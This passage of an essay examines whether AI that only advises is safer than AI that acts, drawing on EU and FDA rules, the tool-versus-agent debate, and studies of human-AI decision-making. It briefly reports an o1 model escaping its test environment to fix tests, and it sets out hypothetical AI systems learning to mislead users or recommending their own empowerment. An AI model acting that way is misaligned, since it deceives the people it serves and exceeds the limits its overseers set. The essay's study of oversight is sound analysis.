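- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and the European Commission reads it narrowly. The Commission treats software that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions as preparatory, but not software that recommends an outcome for the case. The CJEU similarly refused to treat SCHUFA's score as mere preparation. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

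These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026, and *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

### The emergency-call aid

The European Commission's examples include a tool much like the Copenhagen software. It transcribes an emergency call, compares it with earlier calls and helps the call-taker judge how severe the situation is. The draft classifies this tool as high-risk even though it only assists. The Article 6(3) exemption would not apply, because the tool evaluates a specific call.

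A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk. The Copenhagen software used a separate model for transcription. But under the draft, models that work together to influence a decision count as one system, so the transcription model would be high-risk along with the rest.

It is unsettled whether such an aid is also a medical device. Estimating whether a patient's heart has stopped closely resembles diagnosis. Under the draft, triage systems that are medical devices follow the product route, where the rules start to apply eight months later but an independent body usually has to assess the system.

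### The pool alarm

A drowning alarm seems to be a safety component, because the European Commission counts detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function. But the alarm must also be part of a product that needs outside assessment under the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and a swimming pool is not one. Smartwatches and wireless cameras fall under EU radio law, but the July amendment excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference.

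The legal status of wristbands is less certain. EU law on personal protective equipment, which is also in Annex I, puts protection against drowning in its strictest category, where an independent body must approve the product. A maker could argue that a wristband that only calls for help does not protect the wearer. A wristband that only applies fixed limits on depth and time may also not count as AI.

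The use in Annex III of the EU AI Act closest to a drowning alarm is dispatching emergency services. The European Commission's draft would include a system that works without an emergency call only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send these services. The draft mentions police, firefighters, ambulances and search-and-rescue organisations. A pool's own lifeguards probably do not count as emergency services, but an alarm that summoned an ambulance to an unstaffed pool might well be high-risk.

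Marketing could also affect how an alarm is classified. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so promoting an alarm as a way to rate lifeguards' reaction times would probably put it in the high-risk class. The European Commission explains that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not prevent this if the provider's own materials promote the disclaimed use.

An ordinary pool alarm is therefore probably not high-risk, although software that ranks job applicants is. This is odd, because the alarm may have only seconds to help save a life. Pools are left to rely mainly on technical standards and national safety guidance. Operators must still help their staff understand AI, but since July the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

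### The route app

A navigation app on a phone is almost certainly not high-risk. Annex III lists safety components in the management of road traffic, but the European Commission reads this entry as applying only when the user is a road authority or a transport-system operator that a member state has formally identified as critical.

The amended Act counts software as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended. Directions over a missing bridge can endanger people, as the lawsuit over the Hickory crash alleges they did. But a phone app is not part of a product that needs outside assessment. Navigation built into a car might be, because vehicles need official approval before sale. Even then, the Act's oversight rules would not apply directly, because the Act leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle safety laws.

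The difference between advising and acting matters more in a city's traffic control room. The draft classes software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that analyses traffic without triggering any change. However, it also classes a tool that detects power-grid anomalies and supports the staff's decisions as high-risk. The classification seems to depend on how directly a tool protects the infrastructure, so an advisory tool may or may not be high-risk.

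### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name, especially with systems that give information or recommendations;
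- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

To understand the software, a dispatcher in Copenhagen would at least need to know that most of its alerts were false. Article 14 does not expressly require a reason for each alert, so it is unclear whether a dispatcher could oversee the software properly with only a warning on the screen.

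The power to disregard advice suits collision warnings poorly, because pilots must obey them unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. But aviation has its own safety law, and the July amendment requires the EU to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components.

### The American test for a sepsis score

In the United States, the main question is whether software is a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. Since December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision-support software from that definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

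1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

Software that reads mammograms fails Criterion 1. A sepsis score that works from a patient's records has a better chance, but it is usually hard to decide whether a doctor or nurse can check it.

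In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted Criterion 3 strictly. Software failed the criterion if it gave a single recommendation instead of several options, or if it supported urgent decisions. The agency cited a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. In January 2025 it rejected a petition against the guidance, but a year later it relaxed some of the positions it had defended, according to the National Law Review.

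The FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Chen reports in *FDA's 2026 CDS Guidance Redefined the Boundary* (2026) that a revised version replaced it on 29 January. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This policy does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

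The FDA also moved urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, reasoning that professionals who have to act quickly may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

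That gap matters for sepsis, which often develops over hours. If a hospital displays a score for doctors to consult on their rounds, along with the temperature, breathing rate and other values behind it, the software might qualify for the exclusion. If the same score sets off an alarm that interrupts a nurse and calls for immediate treatment, the software is probably a device. The way a hospital delivers the advice could therefore matter as much as the calculation.

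The type of model also affects how easily staff can understand a score. With the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a screen could show how much each measurement contributed to the score. The decision trees in the second version are harder to follow. Even with a full list of contributions, staff would need test results from hospitals like their own to learn how many cases the model misses.

Hospitals adopted Epic's first model without FDA review. Another company, Prenosis, submitted its sepsis tool as a medical device and received FDA authorisation in April 2024. A maker that wanted to avoid device review could argue that the statute does not mention urgency. FDA guidance is not binding, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Such a challenge might succeed, but the FDA's reading makes practical sense, because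 the right to check a tool's reasoning does little for someone who has no time to check it.

### Green's objection and the regulators' answer

Article 14 and the American test are both based on the assumption that people can judge a system's advice if they have the right information. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green added that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and shifting blame for errors to front-line staff. Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

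Regulators have partly accepted that a human reviewer may not catch a system's mistakes. The European Commission does not let a provider avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, and the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy apply however good the oversight is. The FDA warned in 2022 that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have little time, so it regulates urgent alerts as medical devices instead of trusting clinicians to catch the mistakes.

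The duty to stay aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study knew that their computer aid could be wrong, but they still followed most of its wrong prompts.

Article 14 also does not expressly require a provider to test how often overseers catch the system's errors, which is the evidence Green asks for. The FDA comes closer, since it has often asked makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images for studies comparing clinicians' readings with and without the software. But if the software is rarely wrong, clinicians can do well in such a study and still miss most of the software's mistakes.

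## Is an AI that only advises safer than one that acts?

Legal rules often rely on the person who receives advice to catch its errors. AI researchers disagree about whether a similar arrangement would be safe with systems far more capable than a sepsis score or a pool alarm. Some argue that even an AI much smarter than people would be fairly safe if it could only give advice and people took any action themselves.

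### Google Maps as a model for powerful AI

The best-known version of this argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) reviewed a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user to take it or look for another.

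*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the review, describes tools and agents as software with two instructions. Both first calculate which action would best achieve a given result. A tool then explains the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually write the second instruction either way, so Karnofsky expected they could also build a very powerful AI as a tool. He thought such a tool might misread a question but would have no reason to trick anyone.

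The argument depends on four premises:

- The person understands the advice well enough to judge it.
- The person can reject it.
- The person has time to do so.
- The system has no aim of its own in how the person takes the advice.

Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. A tool that needs more data can recommend that people collect it. He thought any developers who built agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals, would also ignore safety research, so stopping them would require security measures.

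### Advice that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later in 2012 that people would often be unable to judge the advice. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a doctor can't tell by reading it whether the protein will fold as predicted.

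Designers could require the AI to explain its plans clearly. But it would then need some measure of which possible explanation is best. Yudkowsky argued that this choice brings back the problem the tool was supposed to avoid. An AI that picks whichever explanation leads to the best outcome might say something false if that leads people to act in the right way.

Even a route app with almost no intelligence might learn to mislead drivers. Suppose it can describe the same detour as "saves 2 minutes", which 40% of drivers accept, or as "heavy traffic ahead", which 70% accept. If its developers train it to get as many acceptances as possible, it will learn to use the second message, even on days when traffic is light. It will do this even though nobody told it to mislead drivers and it can't steer the car. Whether a system has an aim for how people respond to its advice therefore depends on what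 its developers reward, as well as on what it can do.

People can sometimes test an answer without understanding where it came from, so Yudkowsky's point about checking is less general than it looks. He mentions that it took 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check one of its solutions by making the moves. A laboratory could make the cancer protein and test it, although that would take years and might carry its own risks. Hurricane forecasters can't fully explain DeepMind's model, but they can compare its past forecasts with the paths storms took.

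The argument therefore holds if people can test the result before they rely on it, or have a long record of similar results, even if they don't understand the advice. People may have no such test or record for a plan that deals with a one-time event, such as a new epidemic.

### The pull towards letting the software act

Even if AI that only advises were safer, people might not keep it to advising. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition pushes users towards software that acts, because the person becomes the slowest part of the process. The faster the software gets, the greater the speedup from removing the person. Suppose a decision takes the software 50 seconds and the person another 50. Removing the person would double the speed. If better software needs only 5 seconds, removing the person would cut the time from 55 seconds to 5, making the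 process 11 times as fast.

Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and lose the skill to check it. The MASAI breast-screening trial is a mild example of the same tendency towards less human checking, because the software's main attraction was removing the second radiologist from most readings.

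The essay's other argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next or how long to work on a problem learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can also do anything a tool can by limiting itself to giving answers. This supports the claim that the best agent will be at least as capable as the best tool, but it isn't evidence about which is safer. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being made an agent. If someone asks for the best plan and the AI is the most capable resource available, that plan may be to put the AI in charge.

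Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow this process, and they have already slowed it for some narrow systems. Australian pools, for example, are not allowed to replace lifeguards' supervision with drowning alarms.

General AI has moved from advising towards acting. In 2026 the leading general models work as agents, which plan a task, carry out the steps and use other software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, attributes this to user demand and good business sense. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

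Karnofsky was partly right about how such systems would work, since the same language model can answer a question or act on the answer. But a commenter on the repost of his objection pointed out that this makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. A company could build a powerful AI just to give advice and later connect it to a bank account or a laboratory.

### The "Scientist AI" proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) renewed the case for AI that doesn't act. The group, led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, set out a research plan for a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They hope the system would help human scientists, serve as a safeguard on AI agents and assist research into building smarter AI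 safely.

Karnofsky assumed that a tool would have no aims. Bengio and colleagues think designers have to work to make that true. They would use a training objective that does not depend on what happens in the real world. The objective would also have a single best solution, so they expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate.

They also want to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If an AI's election forecast can change how people vote, the AI could make its forecast more accurate by influencing the election. To avoid this, they would ask the AI to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything.

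This safeguard should work against manipulation, but it makes forecasts less useful when many people act on them. A route app can jam a road by recommending it, so a useful traffic forecast has to include the effect of the app's own advice, and the safeguard leaves that effect out.

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is above a limit people have set. A guardrail that blocks actions by itself does more than advise, though wrongly blocking an action is usually safer than wrongly allowing one.

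Human review of blocked actions is less reliable when dangerous actions are rare, because most of the blocks are then likely to be false alarms. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes a million actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and a guardrail blocks 99% of the dangerous actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10 dangerous actions and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who found that 99 out of 100 blocks were needless would probably start approving the blocked actions with little scrutiny, much as hospital staff dismiss many sepsis alerts.

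### Does the person improve the decision?

Being able to reject advice helps only if the advice people reject is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

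The table uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
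| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they beat both mainly where people were already better than the AI. They were less accurate than the better of the two when the task was to choose between set options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or picture, the combination did somewhat better than either alone (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

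One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

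A rough calculation fits that explanation. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, then when one was right and the other wrong, people sided with the right answer about 86% of the time with birds and about 60% of the time with hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would have raised the hotel review figure to 69%.

This weakens the case that a human veto makes AI safer, since organisations have most reason to buy an AI that outperforms their staff. But the comparison is harsh, because nobody may know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better, and the higher of two measured scores is partly luck. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A veto that lowers accuracy on hotel reviews by four percentage points might still be worth having if it also stopped one disaster in a thousand decisions. Experiments of this kind are poorly suited to measuring such a rare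 benefit.

### Experiments with newer AI

Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

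In a May 2026 experiment, combining human answers with an AI's barely improved accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people questions on factual knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer from a few people was right on 49.9%. Using the human answer wherever the AI seemed unsure and the people seemed confident raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

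People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for when to ask a person could have raised accuracy to almost 78%. But the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to when to ask a person.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, but the test had only 122 questions, so that lead is less than one question. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People improved mainly by accepting the AI's correct answers, and hardly by catching its mistakes. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with long documents but not at all with detecting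 deception, a skill that someone overseeing a powerful AI might need.

People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. About two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. They were right to follow or override the AI in 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed it.

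Redesigning the screen didn't help participants tell good advice from bad. With one of the four interfaces, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they were more willing to agree in general, following more of the correct advice (77.4%) but overriding less of the wrong advice (35.4%). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an earlier study with the same pattern, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

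### Call screeners and a faulty score

Experienced staff doing their own jobs can do much better. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing risk scores to the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated how likely it was that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

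A software fault then fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some families' scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Most of the errors were small.

Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked for near-automatic investigation, but only 57% of those marked only because the score was wrong. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results supported their decisions, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

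This is nearly the opposite of what happened in Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed events because the computer didn't prompt them. However, the workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the score. They could have produced the same pattern by giving it some weight and basing the rest of their judgement on the call and the family's records. That still protects children from a faulty score. It worked less well against scores that were too high, which made little difference to the workers' decisions except at the very top of the scale.

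De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had heard the call themselves, had the access and time to look up the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. The study can't separate these influences, because nobody would give child-welfare workers wrong scores in a randomised trial. It also doesn't show whether people who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

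### Who takes the blame

Giving a person the final decision also affects who gets the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest operator for the failure of an automated system, even if that operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish uses the term for an operator who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

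Alerts can easily put people in this position. The dispatchers in Copenhagen had good reason to doubt the software's cardiac arrest alerts. But if one of them dismissed an alert and missed a real arrest, there would be a computer record of the warning on the screen.

Elish's main examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model. The pilots had also spent most of their careers watching the automation fly, and they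 had to take over just after the airspeed sensors failed.

On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court blamed known risks that nobody had dealt with in time, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. The decision reversed a 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, for a combined total of about €2,000 per person who died.

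Elish's idea therefore describes the early reaction to the crash well, but not the legal outcome by 2026. The verdict doesn't refute the idea, because Elish was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability. But it suggests that blame can shift back towards the companies once investigators have the flight recorders and maintenance history, although in this case that took almost 17 years. If an employer holds the only records, a lifeguard or dispatcher may never be cleared of blame in this way. The autopilot on Flight 447 was flying the plane, rather than advising the pilots, until it disconnected, so automating more of the work doesn't remove the problem if a person has to take over in an emergency.

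### When the premises hold

A narrow system usually has no goal for how people respond to its advice. Collision-warning software, for example, applies fixed rules to a few measurements and has no model of the pilot that it could use to persuade them. But the company behind a system may have such goals, as when Google steered some drivers away from busy roads to improve overall traffic. Software that learns from people's reactions can also become manipulative without anyone intending it, and a general AI that converses with people has far more ways to influence them than a route app does.

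Even among narrow systems, the time people have to consider advice ranges from hours for hurricane forecasters to seconds for pilots, who must normally obey it. For a general agent, the number of decisions is as much of a problem as their speed. If an agent takes 2,000 steps in a day and a person spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. People will want to skip approving the routine steps, and software will then have to decide which steps are routine.

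People can nearly always reject advice in principle. They judge when to reject it well if they have information the system lacks and know how to do the job without the system, like the Allegheny call workers, but badly if the AI is better at the task and they see only its answer. General models are putting people in that second position in more and more kinds of work. Even specialists can struggle, as radiologists did when they were given deliberately wrong suggestions.

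An AI that only advises is safer when the person can check its advice against something else. Without such a check, human approval mostly delays the action and means someone can be blamed if it goes wrong. The delay can still be useful before an irreversible action, such as releasing a new organism or shutting down a power station. These decisions are rare enough that a person could spend a day on each, ask for a second opinion and refuse if the advice still can't be checked.
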